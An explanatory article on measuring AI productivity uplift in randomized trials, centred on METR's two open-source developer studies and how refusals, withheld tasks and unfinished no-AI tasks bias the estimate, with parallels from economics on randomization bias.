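# Estimating AI productivity uplift when participants avoid the control condition

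## What is AI uplift, and why does measuring it require work done without AI?

AI uplift is the factor by which artificial intelligence raises a person's productivity. If a programmer needs three hours for a job without AI and two hours with it, the uplift on that job is 1.5. A factor below 1 means that AI slowed the work down. METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI systems, used nearly the same definition in a note on how AI changes people's choice of tasks, taking uplift to be the ratio of the time before AI to the time after it (METR, 2026). The note distinguished this from uplift in value, which also counts what people gain by rearranging their work. In AI safety, "uplift" also often refers to the help an AI system might give someone who wants to build a weapon. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards,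 avoids the word as a main label because it suggests that AI must help.

Researchers usually measure uplift with a randomized trial, which randomly assigns people or tasks to a condition with AI or one without it. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about 16 uplift studies, on subjects from biological risk to software engineering, and 15 of them were randomized trials. METR has run two randomized trials with open-source developers, who maintain publicly available software. In a report on the later trial, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) wrote that developers declined to take part, held back tasks and left tasks unfinished because they did not want to work without AI, a problem that grows as AI improves.

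### Why not just ask?

Asking people how much AI helps them is easy and doesn't require anyone to stop using it. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI.

Developers' own estimates of AI uplift were wrong in METR's first trial, in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 developers expected AI to cut the time they spent on their tasks by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut that time by 20%. Their recorded times were 19% longer when AI was allowed.

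These developers had a fair idea of which tasks were long. Their forecasts of how long individual tasks would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without. They went wrong in comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. People may judge this better now that AI makes a larger difference, but there is little evidence. In May 2026, METR knew of no other study that had collected both survey answers and experimental results from the same people on the same measure.

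### Two times for every task

Statisticians describe the difficulty in terms of potential outcomes, an approach that *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) traces to work on randomized experiments in the 1920s. For a given person, each task has two potential completion times, T1 with AI allowed and T0 without AI. The person does the task once, so a researcher observes only one of these times. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) calls this the "fundamental problem of causal inference", a term coined by the statistician Paul Holland. Repeating the task doesn't solve the problem, because a developer who has fixed a bug once already knows the fix.

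Without an experiment, a developer's choice of when to use AI can distort the estimate of uplift. Suppose she does equal numbers of routine and intricate tasks. Routine tasks take her two hours without AI and one hour with it. Intricate tasks take her eight hours either way, so she uses AI on every routine task and no intricate ones. Someone who compares her AI-assisted tasks (one hour each) with her unassisted tasks (eight hours each) will conclude that AI makes her eight times as fast. The true uplift is a factor of 2 on routine tasks and 1, meaning no speedup, on intricate ones.

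If a coin flip instead decides, task by task, whether she may use AI, each group of tasks will be about half routine and half intricate. The no-AI group will then include routine tasks that take her two hours each. Those times are the missing T0s, which her ordinary work never produces. Randomization balances both recorded and unrecorded characteristics of the tasks, so, as *A Survey of Causal Inference Frameworks* (2022) explains, the difference between the two groups' averages is enough to estimate the average effect, though it doesn't reveal the effect on any single task.

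### Measuring in logarithms

Researchers report the result in several ways that are easy to confuse. Becker and colleagues gave the percentage change in completion time, and they conceded that calling this "speedup" is a mild abuse of language, since the word properly refers to a rate. If s is the time change written as a fraction, then

uplift = T0 / T1 = 1 / (1 + s).

Tasks that take 19% longer with AI have an uplift of 1/1.19, or 0.84. METR estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who returned for the second trial, which is an uplift of 1/0.82, or 1.22.

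For calculation it is better to take logarithms, so that

log uplift = log T0 − log T1.

On this scale, doubling and halving are the same distance from zero, which isn't true of percentages. Percentages also make large uplifts look more similar than they are. A 90% time saving is twice the uplift of an 80% saving, though the two numbers look close.

| Time change | Uplift | Log uplift |
|---|---|---|
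| +100% | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| +19% | 0.84 | −0.17 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| −18% | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| −50% | 2.00 | 0.69 |
| −80% | 5.00 | 1.61 |
| −90% | 10.00 | 2.30 |

Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log(forecast) + ε,

where T is the time the task actually took, AI equals 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if it did not, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The log uplift is −β, and the time change is exp(β) − 1. The forecast is the developer's own guess, made before the coin flip, of how long the task would take without AI. It stands in for difficulty, and including it corrects for bad luck in the draw. In the first trial the AI-allowed tasks happened to look somewhat harder in advance (an average forecast of 116 minutes, against 106 for the others). The raw average time was 34% longer with AI allowed; after the correction it was 19% longer.

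Averaging logarithms gives every task the same weight, however long it is, which matters when AI helps much more on some tasks than on others. For the invented developer, the average log uplift corresponds to a factor of 1.41, halfway between 1 and 2 on the log scale. But one task of each kind takes her ten hours without AI and nine with it, a ratio of only 1.11, because the long tasks, which AI does not speed up, make up most of the total. The two figures agree when AI changes the time for every task by the same factor. Becker and colleagues needed a similar assumption, that ε does not depend on whether AI is allowed, to interpret their result as a ratio of average times.

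### What the trial estimates

A study's estimand is the exact quantity the researchers want to estimate. To state it, they specify which people and tasks the result covers, the two conditions they are comparing, and what they measure. "The effect of AI on programmers" is too vague to be an estimand.

The no-AI condition needs to be defined carefully, because nobody works without any tools. Some studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed gave the control group basic internet search, and others gave it access to human experts or different software. Becker and colleagues banned generative AI, including code completion based on language models, but let developers use search engines, some of which use AI internally. A stricter ban would probably have made T0 longer and the uplift larger.

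The AI-allowed condition is even looser, since developers could use any AI tool or none. Becker and colleagues checked a sample of screen recordings and found that developers never prompted an AI model in 16.4% of the AI-allowed recordings and used AI in 3 of the 54 no-AI recordings, about 6%. Random assignment therefore raised the share of tasks done with AI from roughly 6% to roughly 84%, rather than from 0% to 100%.

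Comparing the groups as they were randomly assigned, regardless of what people then did, gives the intention-to-treat effect. In these trials, it is the effect of permitting AI, which is often what an employer or a forecaster wants to know, since people also skip AI in ordinary work when they don't expect it to help. It will usually be closer to zero than the effect of using AI. Dropping the tasks on which people didn't follow their assignment would bring back the self-selection that randomization removed, because people choose when not to follow it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore makes intention-to-treat the primary analysis.

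### Flipping the coin for tasks or for people

Both METR trials randomized tasks. Developers listed the tasks they meant to do before a coin flip assigned each one to a condition. If they had defined tasks afterwards, AI could have changed what counted as a task, for instance by making it easy to split one job into three.

Randomizing tasks lets a study compare each person with themselves. Programmers differ enormously in speed, so with 16 participants, comparing eight people who use AI with eight who don't could easily miss an uplift of 1.2. When the same people do tasks in both groups, most of the differences between them cancel. But everyone then has to accept a ban on AI for about half of their tasks, and everyone sees each task before deciding whether to enter it in the study.

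The alternative is to randomize people instead of tasks, so that each participant does everything either with AI or without it. METR considered this design after its second trial. It makes participants' choice of which tasks to enter less of a problem, but the study needs many more people to reach the same precision, and refusals to join become a bigger problem. Someone willing to work without AI on half their tasks may well be unwilling to risk losing it on all of them.

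### Where avoidance enters

A task that takes two hours with AI takes 2.4 hours without it if the uplift is 1.22, and twenty hours if the uplift is 10. The burden of supplying a T0, the time a task takes without AI, therefore rises with the uplift, and it is heaviest for the people and tasks that matter most to the estimate. Participants can avoid this burden by declining to join, keeping a task out of the study, leaving an assigned task unfinished, or using AI on tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The invented developer can illustrate each of these. Her uplift, averaged in logs, is 1.41 when she complies fully with the study.

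Her colleague does only routine work, so his uplift is 2 on every task. If both join the trial and contribute the same number of tasks, the average measured uplift will be 1.68. If he declines to join, it will be 1.41, which is accurate for her but too low as an average for the two of them.

If she joins but submits only her intricate tasks, the measured uplift will be 1. That figure is correct for every task in the study but inaccurate for her working week as a whole.

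Participants decline to join or withhold tasks before random assignment, so the remaining tasks are still divided fairly into two groups. The study therefore keeps its internal validity, meaning that the difference it finds is the effect of permitting AI on those people and tasks. But it loses external validity, the extent to which the finding applies to other people and tasks. Collecting more data in the same way won't fix this, because the larger sample would also lack the missing people and tasks.

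Unfinished tasks bias the estimate in a different way, by leaving the two groups with different mixtures of work. The error can go in either direction. Suppose she submits all her tasks and completes the AI-allowed ones, but abandons the intricate tasks in the no-AI condition. Every recorded no-AI time is then two hours, while the AI-allowed times still include the eight-hour tasks. The estimated uplift is 0.71, an apparent slowdown, although AI slowed none of her tasks. If she had abandoned the routine no-AI tasks instead, the estimate would have been 2.83, higher than her uplift on any task. An intention-to-treat analysis cannot correct this by itself, because it needs a time for every task in each group and the abandoned tasks have none.

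Disobeying the assignment leaves the groups intact but corrupts the data. If she quietly uses AI on her routine no-AI tasks, their times fall from two hours to one and the estimated uplift is 1. That estimate correctly shows that the instruction changed nothing, but it is useless for measuring the effect of AI. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected cheating to be a much bigger problem in AI studies than in drug trials, where control patients probably cannot get the drug. A developer in the no-AI condition usually has the AI installed on the same computer.

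## What happened when developers were asked to work without AI?

In METR's early 2025 trial, nearly all developers put up with working without AI. In its second trial, which began about half a year later, enough developers avoided the no-AI condition that METR stopped trusting the estimate.

### The early-2025 trial

Becker and colleagues wanted developers who knew their code well, so they wrote to active contributors to popular open-source projects on GitHub and advertised in online programming forums. Fifty-one developers filled in a survey, METR picked out about 20 who had enough experience and were free to take part, and 16 supplied the data. They had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were large and mature, averaging 1.1 million lines of code.

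The recruitment notice warned that METR might forbid AI on some tasks, so people who disliked the idea may have chosen not to apply. Becker and colleagues attributed the losses they saw during recruitment to inexperience and scheduling, but they had no record of people who read the notice and never applied.

Developers listed real tasks for the coin flip, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and METR asked for tasks of two hours or less where possible. Developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After the coin flip, they did their tasks in any order, usually recorded their screens, and submitted the finished code to the project, where another developer typically reviewed it. They then reported how long they had actively worked on each task, including any corrections after the review. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in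 AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

METR paid developers $150 an hour in both conditions. Becker and colleagues decided against a bonus for each finished task, because developers might have split tasks up or handed in worse code to earn it.

Developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The regression estimated a 19% slowdown, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% (an uplift of 0.72 to 0.98). The data therefore fit anything from a trivial slowdown to a serious one, but they fit a speedup poorly. The developers had forecast a 24% time saving. Outside experts, whom METR asked for predictions while the trial was still running, were even further off. On average, 34 economists expected a saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists expected 38%.

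The developers' mistaken forecasts help explain why so few of them avoided the no-AI condition. On average, they predicted that a task would take about 112 minutes without AI and 85 minutes with it. They therefore expected working without AI to add a little under half an hour per task, and METR was paying them well for that time.

Developers' forecasts were wrong on average but still helped identify which tasks suited AI. AI did not slow developers down on tasks where they expected to save at least a third of their time, and the slowdown grew steadily as the expected saving shrank. The groups in this comparison are small, but the pattern suggests that developers who hold back the tasks they most want AI for are holding back tasks where AI helps more.

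### Missing work in the first trial

Even in this trial, some of the data were missing or doubtful, and the appendices by Becker and colleagues describe the problems. METR stopped collecting work from three developers. Two worked on a project or projects that had paused development indefinitely, and the third had cheated on many of the first tasks they submitted. METR paid all three in full and excluded their tasks from the results. Removing a whole person takes tasks out of both conditions, so it doesn't unbalance the comparison. But someone who can't keep away from AI may also be someone it helps a lot, and the trial lost that person's data.

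The remaining developers rarely used AI when it was forbidden. The screen recordings showed three cases, at least one of which looked accidental. METR's labelers started with the shorter recordings, so the 6% rate of forbidden AI use reflects short tasks more than long ones.

Some assigned tasks never got done. Developers had promised to finish all of them, but these projects were not their full-time jobs. Three developers left seven no-AI tasks unfinished, and four developers left six AI-allowed tasks unfinished. Becker and colleagues recalculated the result for various subsets:

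| Developers included | Slowdown with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| All 16 | 19% |
| Those who left no AI-allowed task unfinished | 21% |
| Those who left no no-AI task unfinished | 42% |
| Those who left no task of either kind unfinished | 21% |

The 42% is odd because that group includes everyone in the last row, and the paper doesn't explain it. With so few developers, removing one or two can change the estimate a lot. Still, none of the subsets suggests that unfinished tasks caused the slowdown.

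Developers also deliberately dropped 24 tasks, including 11 they found too hard, five that were no longer relevant, and three that someone else had already done. The 11 hard tasks are the most worrying, because a task can be too hard without AI but manageable with it. Developers told Becker and colleagues that the ban on AI was not the reason, and the researchers reached the same conclusion when they reviewed the dropped tasks. They did not publish how many of the 24 came from each condition, but more of the finished tasks were in the AI condition (136 against 110). A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten, so this is weak evidence that developers dropped more no-AI tasks. If METR had already assigned all 24, about 13% of the assigned tasks have no completion time.

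Another 27 tasks had a time for the main work but none for corrections, because no one had reviewed their code by the time the trial ended. Becker and colleagues estimated each missing time as the average correction time in the same condition, 15 minutes with AI allowed and 9 minutes without. They then tried extreme values, assuming an hour of corrections for the unreviewed tasks in one condition and none for those in the other. The slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%, whichever condition got the hour.

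Developers reported their own task times and could have misjudged them. For tasks with usable recordings, the estimated slowdown was 25% based on recording length and 24% based on the reported times. This check worked because developers mostly did one thing at a time, which soon changed.

### The trial that began in August 2025

METR's *Progress Report* (2025), covering June to August, called the method a promising way to get early warning that AI was automating AI research. METR started the second trial in August 2025, using the same design, to see how the effect changed as the tools improved. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

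| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Start | February 2025 | August 2025 |
| Developers | 16 | 57 (10 returning, 47 new) |
| Projects | 14, mostly large and mature | 143, including smaller and newer ones |
| Tasks | 246 | More than 800 |
| Pay | $150 an hour | $50 an hour |
| Time change | +19% (+2% to +39%) | Returning: −18% (−38% to +9%). New: −4% (−15% to +9%) |
| Uplift | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) | Returning: 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61). New: 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

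Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result shows by itself that AI sped people up. The returning developers' result looks different from the first trial's, because the two intervals overlap only between +2% and +9%. But it includes only ten of the original 16 developers, and METR does not say why the other six are absent. If those six were the keenest users of AI, the true change since early 2025 was larger than the difference between the two results.

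The new developers' estimated saving was only 4%, which is harder to explain. After the first trial, METR suspected that AI helped less in big, old projects whose developers already knew the code thoroughly. The second trial brought in smaller and newer projects, where AI would then be expected to help more. The low estimate could be due to chance, since the new developers' interval lies entirely inside the returning developers' interval. New recruits may also have kept more of the tasks best suited to AI out of the trial. The blogger TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a 6% speedup across the whole sample.

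### Refusing, withholding and abandoning

During 2025, many open-source developers started using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. An agent takes an instruction in ordinary language, then edits files and runs tests by itself, often for several minutes or longer. For developers used to agents, working without AI was a bigger loss than it had been for Cursor users in the spring.

Some developers refused to take part. According to METR, recruiting and keeping developers became harder, and a growing share said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay and on tasks they chose themselves. One developer from the first trial, invited back for the second, felt "torn" because they wanted to help but also felt that "I really like using AI!" METR did not report how many developers refused, so the effect on the sample is unknown.

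Among the developers who did join, between 30% and 50% told METR in a survey that they were not submitting some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. If all 57 answered, that is between 17 and 28 developers, each of whom may have withheld one task or most of their tasks. METR's impression was that only a minority of tasks were withheld, but the trial has no record of them.

One of the new developers described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, writing, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." If those estimates were right, the uplift on such a task is 10, and the developer loses 18 hours if the coin flip rules out AI. Developers in the first trial had expected to lose less than 30 minutes. Pay hardly helps, since the developer still preferred to keep these tasks out of the study when 18 extra hours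 at $50 an hour would have earned them $900, assuming METR paid for all of them. Another participant said "my head's going to explode" at the thought of doing too much work the old way, and compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

A third group submitted tasks but were less likely to complete those assigned to the no-AI condition, and one developer completed none of them. In the first trial, accidental losses were nearly equal in the two conditions, at seven and six. METR did not publish the corresponding numbers for the second trial, or any rate of forbidden AI use.

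The results are harder to interpret because METR cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour between the trials, and a developer who would accept the no-AI condition for $150 might not accept it for $50. Based on interviews and surveys, METR thought that the lower pay had contributed but that higher expectations of AI were the main cause. The trial can't separate the two explanations, because the pay fell while the tools were improving and nobody in the second trial received the old rate. The published quotations from developers favor METR's explanation, since they are about how unpleasant or slow work without AI has become and none of them mentions money.

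### Timing several agents at once

Agents also made it difficult to say how long a task took. In the first trial, developers spent only about 4% of their time in the AI-allowed condition waiting for AI output, according to the labeled recordings. A coding agent can work for much longer without help, and some developers told METR that they often worked on something unrelated in the meantime, which made it hard to report the time they had spent on each task.

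Suppose a task would take a developer 60 minutes by hand. She spends 10 minutes writing instructions for an agent, the agent works for 50 minutes while she does something else, and she spends 15 minutes checking the result. The uplift is 2.4 if she reports the 25 minutes in which she was active, but 0.8 if she reports the 75 minutes from start to finish, in which case AI appears to have slowed her down.

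Developers in the first trial were asked to report active time, which gives the more sensible answer in this example. But active time is hard to add up when someone is glancing at an agent's progress every few minutes. It also leaves out how much switching attention slows her other work. If that other work is a no-AI task, the interruptions will lengthen it and make AI look better than it is.

The error can become large when a developer runs several agents at once. If she supervises three agents for an hour and reports an hour for each task, she has recorded three hours of work. If each task would have taken an hour by hand, the measured uplift is 1, but the actual uplift is 3. Screen recordings showed how long tasks took in the first trial, but they would not settle it here because one recording now covers several tasks.

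Comparing times also assumes that the finished work is equally good in both conditions. Some developers in the second trial told METR that it wasn't, and mentioned differences in code quality and in how much documentation or testing they chose to add. The recorded times will understate AI's benefit if it leads people to write more tests, and overstate it if it leads them to accept worse code.

In the first trial, Becker and colleagues found that developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI. The difference could easily have been due to chance, and the extra code was not necessarily useful. Most projects in that trial had strict code reviews, which kept the quality of finished work fairly even. METR did not say whether the smaller and newer projects in the second trial had equally strict reviews.

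Some developers also said that agents had changed which kinds of tasks they took on, so their work in the trial differed from what they would otherwise have done. METR judged refusals and withheld tasks to be more severe problems than those with timing, quality, unfinished tasks and changed habits.

### What METR concluded

METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it declined to say by how much. It wrote that the new data were "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase, and that the central estimate was probably "a bad proxy" for the real effect on these developers. It thought the true speedup was likely larger than the measured one, because the missing people and tasks were the ones AI would help most. It announced that it would change the study's design.

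METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for a wider audience, was somewhat bolder. It said the new data suggested that recent models cause "material acceleration", and it also called the trial method "now unreliable". Both statements can be true if the data are good enough to show the direction of the effect but not its size. However, the evidence for the direction comes partly from what developers told METR, and the developers in the first trial had been wrong about whether AI sped them up. The returning developers' measured times are better evidence, and they are consistent with a small slowdown.

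Some readers ignored these reservations. *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post from April, complained about posts announcing that a METR study had now found an 18% productivity boost. The figure is a reduction in time, it applies only to the ten returning developers, and METR did not endorse it as an estimate of the current effect. The blog post itself exaggerated when it said that developers "won't work without" AI. Fifty-seven developers agreed to work without it on some of their tasks, although METR did give the rise in refusals as its main reason for distrusting the data.

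By early December 2026, no one appears to have published a third trial in which experienced developers do their own tasks and a random draw decides whether they may use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, gave everyone the same task with AI and randomized which of two models they used. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), which cites both METR trials, found that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) asked developers to rate 26 aspects of their work with and without AI, but did not measure completion times. Its review of controlled experiments, written in November 2026, still cites the early-2025 trial as evidence on experienced open-source developers.

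## How do refusing to join and withholding tasks bias the estimate?

METR described the estimate from its second trial as a likely lower bound on the true effect. That is right only if people are more likely to avoid the no-AI condition when AI actually helps them more. The size of the error depends on how strong that tendency is and how much work is missing from the trial.

### The gap between submitted tasks and all tasks

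Consider all the tasks a developer does in a month. Let U be the log uplift of a task, and let S be 1 if she submits the task to the study and 0 if she withholds it. The average of S is p, the share of her tasks that she submits. The trial can at best estimate the average of U over the submitted tasks, which is

average U of submitted tasks = E(U × S) / p,

where E stands for the average over all her tasks. Multiplying by S drops the withheld tasks from the sum, and dividing by p corrects for having fewer tasks.

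Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. Statisticians define the covariance of U and S as E(U × S) − p × E(U). Dividing that by p gives

Cov(U, S) / p = average U of submitted tasks − average U of all tasks.

The right-hand side is the error from withholding. If she tends to submit the tasks that AI helps less, the error is negative and the trial understates uplift. If her choice of tasks is unrelated to uplift, the error is zero. Dividing by p makes the error from a given covariance larger when she submits few tasks, because the estimate then comes from a small and unusual part of her work.

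Because S is always 0 or 1, the same gap can take a form that is easier to use:

gap = (1 − p) × (average U of submitted tasks − average U of withheld tasks).

The covariance also equals the correlation between U and S multiplied by the standard deviation of each. So the estimate is biased only if uplift varies between tasks, some tasks enter the study and others don't, and uplift is correlated with whether a task enters. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) lists the same three conditions for trials in general and credits them to Olsen and colleagues. If AI sped up every task by the same factor, a developer could withhold any tasks without biasing the estimate.

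### An example with ten tasks

Suppose the developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each without AI and 6% less with it, which is the average saving TFD found in METR's data. The other two take 20 hours each without AI and two with it, like the tasks one METR participant described avoiding. She submits the eight and withholds the two.

| | Submitted | Withheld | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 8 | 2 | 10 |
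| Total hours without AI | 16 | 40 | 56 |
| Total hours with AI | 15.04 | 4 | 19.04 |
| Average log uplift | 0.062 | 2.303 | 0.510 |
| Uplift from average of logs | 1.06 | 10 | 1.67 |
| Uplift from total hours | 1.06 | 10 | 2.94 |

The gap is 0.2 × (0.062 − 2.303), or −0.448. Dividing the covariance, −0.359, by 0.8 gives the same number. Because the gap is in logs, its exponential is the ratio of the measured uplift to the true average. That ratio is exp(−0.448), or 0.64, so the measured uplift of 1.06 is 64% of the true average of 1.67.

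Measured in total hours, the uplift on all ten tasks is 2.94, because the two withheld tasks account for 71% of the hours she would need without AI. The 2.94 figure assumes she would have spent 40 hours doing the two withheld tasks by hand. If she would have skipped them, it overstates how much she gained from AI. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, reports that AI mostly speeds him up on things he wouldn't otherwise spend time on.

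The size of the bias depends as much on how much AI helps with the missing tasks as on how many are missing. METR argued that the bias is limited because only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, and a small missing share does help. But this developer withholds only a fifth of her tasks, and the trial's estimate still leaves out most of the benefit. If she had only one of the long tasks, making nine tasks in all, the true uplift would be 1.36. If she had both but AI only halved the time they took, it would be 1.21.

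### From tasks to people

The formula also applies to people. U becomes a developer's average log uplift, S is 1 if the developer joins the study, and p is the share of eligible developers who join. Suppose 60 of 100 developers join and average an uplift of 1.2, while the 40 who refuse average 2. The gap is 0.4 × (0.182 − 0.693), or −0.204, so the true average uplift is 1.47.

The gaps from refusing to join and from withholding tasks add on a log scale. If the 60 who joined also withheld tasks, so that the trial measured 1.06 instead of 1.2, withholding would add −0.124 to the −0.204 from refusals. The total gap would be −0.328, and the measured figure would be 72% of the true one.

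Withholding can bias the result even when people choose the withheld tasks at random. For example, two developers might each have ten tasks, with an AI uplift of 1.1 on every task for the first developer and 2 on every task for the second. The first submits all ten tasks, and the second submits five chosen at random. An analysis that counts every task equally then gives the second developer half as much weight as the first, and the geometric mean uplift comes out at 1.34 instead of 1.48. Researchers can correct this error by giving each developer equal weight, provided that the developers do similar amounts of work. Reweighting can't correct the error when a developer withholds the tasks AI helps with most, because the study contains no tasks like them.

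### Randomization bias

Economists had the same problem when they began using randomized trials to evaluate job training and welfare programs. Some people may drop out because they might not get the treatment, so random assignment changes who takes part and therefore changes the estimate. Economists call this randomization bias. *Randomization and Social Policy Evaluation Revisited* (Heckman, 2020) reissues a 1992 paper that set out the problem, which Heckman and Jeffrey Smith took up again in a 1995 companion paper. Heckman pointed out that the statistical theory of randomized experiments came from agriculture, where "plots of ground do not respond to anticipated treatments of fertilizer."

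Heckman asked when a trial gives the average effect for the people who would take part in a program if there were no trial. It does if random assignment doesn't change their decisions about taking part. Even if it does change them, the trial can still give the right average if either the program has the same effect on everyone (U doesn't vary) or people's decisions are unrelated to how much each of them would gain (U and S are uncorrelated).

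The bias should be smaller when participants have little idea how much they would benefit, because people can't act on gains they don't know about. Job training applicants may have no way of knowing, but developers who use AI every day have at least some idea. Some told METR that they held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, which Heckman's conditions rule out.

Heckman's main evidence came from an evaluation of the Job Training Partnership Act, the main US government training program of the 1980s. More than 90% of the training centers that the evaluators approached refused to take part. In a survey of 228 centers, 62% raised concerns about the ethics or public relations of random assignment, and 48% feared that creating a control group would make it harder to meet their recruitment goals. To get any centers to join, the evaluators raised compensation sevenfold. For some centers they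 also cut the share of applicants to be turned away from a half to as little as a sixth, which made the control group smaller and the result less precise. Heckman suspected that the centers that agreed were those the experiment would disrupt least.

He also cited a medical study of children in which 4% of parents refused the part without random assignment. When researchers asked a subsample of the same parents to join a randomized trial of equally unthreatening treatments, 34% refused, so random assignment itself put parents off.

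### What is known about people who refuse

It is hard to find out whether people who refuse to join would have responded differently to the treatment. In a trial for cirrhosis, a liver disease, Heckman noted that the control patients died at a much lower rate than the patients who had refused to join, although both groups received the same care. The refusers were evidently different, probably sicker, but their higher death rate doesn't show whether the treatment would have worked better or worse for them. Likewise, if slow programmers decline an AI trial, the measured uplift is still right as long as AI speeds up slow and fast programmers by the same factor.

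Most of the medical evidence doesn't show whether volunteers gain more or less from treatment than other patients, which is what the covariance depends on. *Does Random Treatment Assignment Cause Harm to Research Participants?* reviewed 25 studies comparing trial participants with eligible non-participants. On average, 45% of eligible patients agreed to random assignment. Participants and non-participants were about equally healthy at the start in 17 of the studies, while participants were less healthy in seven and healthier in one. *Benefits of Participation in Clinical Trials*, which pools the findings of earlier reviews, describes a review in which 98 of 117 comparisons found no significant difference in outcomes between the two groups. These results are weak evidence that volunteers are typical patients.

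A British trial came closer to an answer because official records covered everyone, including the people missing from the trial. Between 2003 and 2007, the UK government tested Employment Retention and Advancement, a program that offered coaching and cash bonuses to unemployed people who found work. More than 16,000 people in six districts entered the random draw, but 23% of the eligible long-term unemployed and 30% of the eligible lone parents did not. Some refused, and job advisers never offered others a place, in some cases apparently because the advisers had placement targets and wanted to keep clients who would find work quickly.

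Sianesi (2012), in *Dealing with randomisation bias in a social experiment*, used those records to match the missing people to participants with similar work histories and circumstances, and so predict how the missing people would have responded. Among the long-term unemployed, the predicted effect on days in work was 29% larger for all eligible people than for participants alone. The predicted effect on yearly earnings was 48% larger (£580 against £393), though this difference was not statistically significant.

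Sianesi revised the conclusion later that year in *Dealing with randomisation bias in a social experiment exploiting the randomisation itself* (2012). She checked the matching by comparing the missing people with the trial's control group. Neither had received the program, so if the records captured everything relevant, matched people in the two groups should have worked about equally. The missing people worked about nine fewer days in the year. After she corrected for this, the estimated effect was 4.8 extra days of work for all eligible people and 4.6 for participants, which is practically no bias. In the journal version, *Evidence of randomisation bias in a large-scale social experiment* (2017), Sianesi measured separately how random assignment affects participation and how representative the results remain. About a quarter of eligible people were missing from the British trial, but the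 estimated effect hardly changed, which suggests that random assignment can reduce participation while the results remain representative.

Researchers could run a version of her check in AI trials. Developers presumably do most of their withheld tasks with AI, so researchers could ask them to record how long those tasks take, then compare the times with those for similar AI-allowed tasks in the trial. A difference would show that the withheld tasks are unusual in some way the records miss. But researchers still wouldn't know T0 for the withheld tasks, and they could match a withheld task only if the trial contained similar ones. For example, they couldn't match a 20-hour job that AI can do in two hours if nobody ever submitted a job like it.

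### Is the measured uplift a lower bound?

Selection pushes the estimate down only if the missing work has a higher average log uplift than the work in the trial. Even then, the lower bound applies to the estimate a very large trial would produce, and METR's trial was not very large. Its estimated uplift for new developers is 1.04, with a confidence interval that starts at 0.92, so the true uplift could still be below 1.04. The lower-bound claim also doesn't account for errors in recorded times, some of which make AI look better than it is.

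One reason the missing work might not have higher uplift is that developers withhold tasks based on the uplift they expect, which may differ from the uplift they would get. If they overestimated every task's uplift by the same factor, they would still withhold the tasks with the highest uplift, and the lower bound would hold. But if their forecasts were unrelated to the true uplift, withholding tasks would be no different from losing them at random. The reality is more likely between these two cases, because the tasks with the highest forecasts will tend to include the ones a developer has overestimated most. In the ten-task example, if AI actually saves no time on the two long tasks, the true uplift is 1.05, slightly below the measured 1.06.

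TFD tested whether developers' forecasts predicted the time AI saved in METR's second trial. AI reduced the actual time by 12% (an uplift of 1.14) on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% (an uplift of 1.05) on the others. This fits the pattern from the first trial and supports METR's view that developers are withholding tasks with higher uplift.

The support is modest, though. TFD reported no confidence intervals and picked the one-hour threshold after some experimentation, because higher thresholds seemed to give larger differences. The threshold is also awkward because it partly sorts tasks by length. A task forecast to fall from eight hours to seven lands in the high-saving group with an expected uplift of only 1.14, while one forecast to fall from 50 minutes to five lands in the other group with an expected uplift of 10. The comparison also includes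 only tasks that participants were willing to submit.

Some people avoid the no-AI condition because they enjoy using AI. If they enjoy it more when it speeds them up more, the estimate is still a lower bound. But AI could also make a dull job more pleasant without making it faster, and developers who avoid doing such jobs by hand would be withholding tasks with little uplift. Researchers rarely record what people prefer before assigning them to AI or to something else. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) did so for conversations with an AI or a human partner. In one comparison, 332 of 487 people chose the AI, and 149 of those 332 talked to a human anyway. AI gave better support only to people who had chosen it. This link between preference and benefit may not carry over to software, because getting one's choice is more likely to make a conversation feel supportive than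 to make a bug easier to fix.

Refusals over low pay are even harder to interpret, because a developer who turns down $50 an hour may have better-paid work. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) proves that the bias can be large only if a single unrecorded factor explains much of both who takes part and how the effect varies. If earning power determines who refuses but is unrelated to uplift, the refusals make the study smaller without biasing it.

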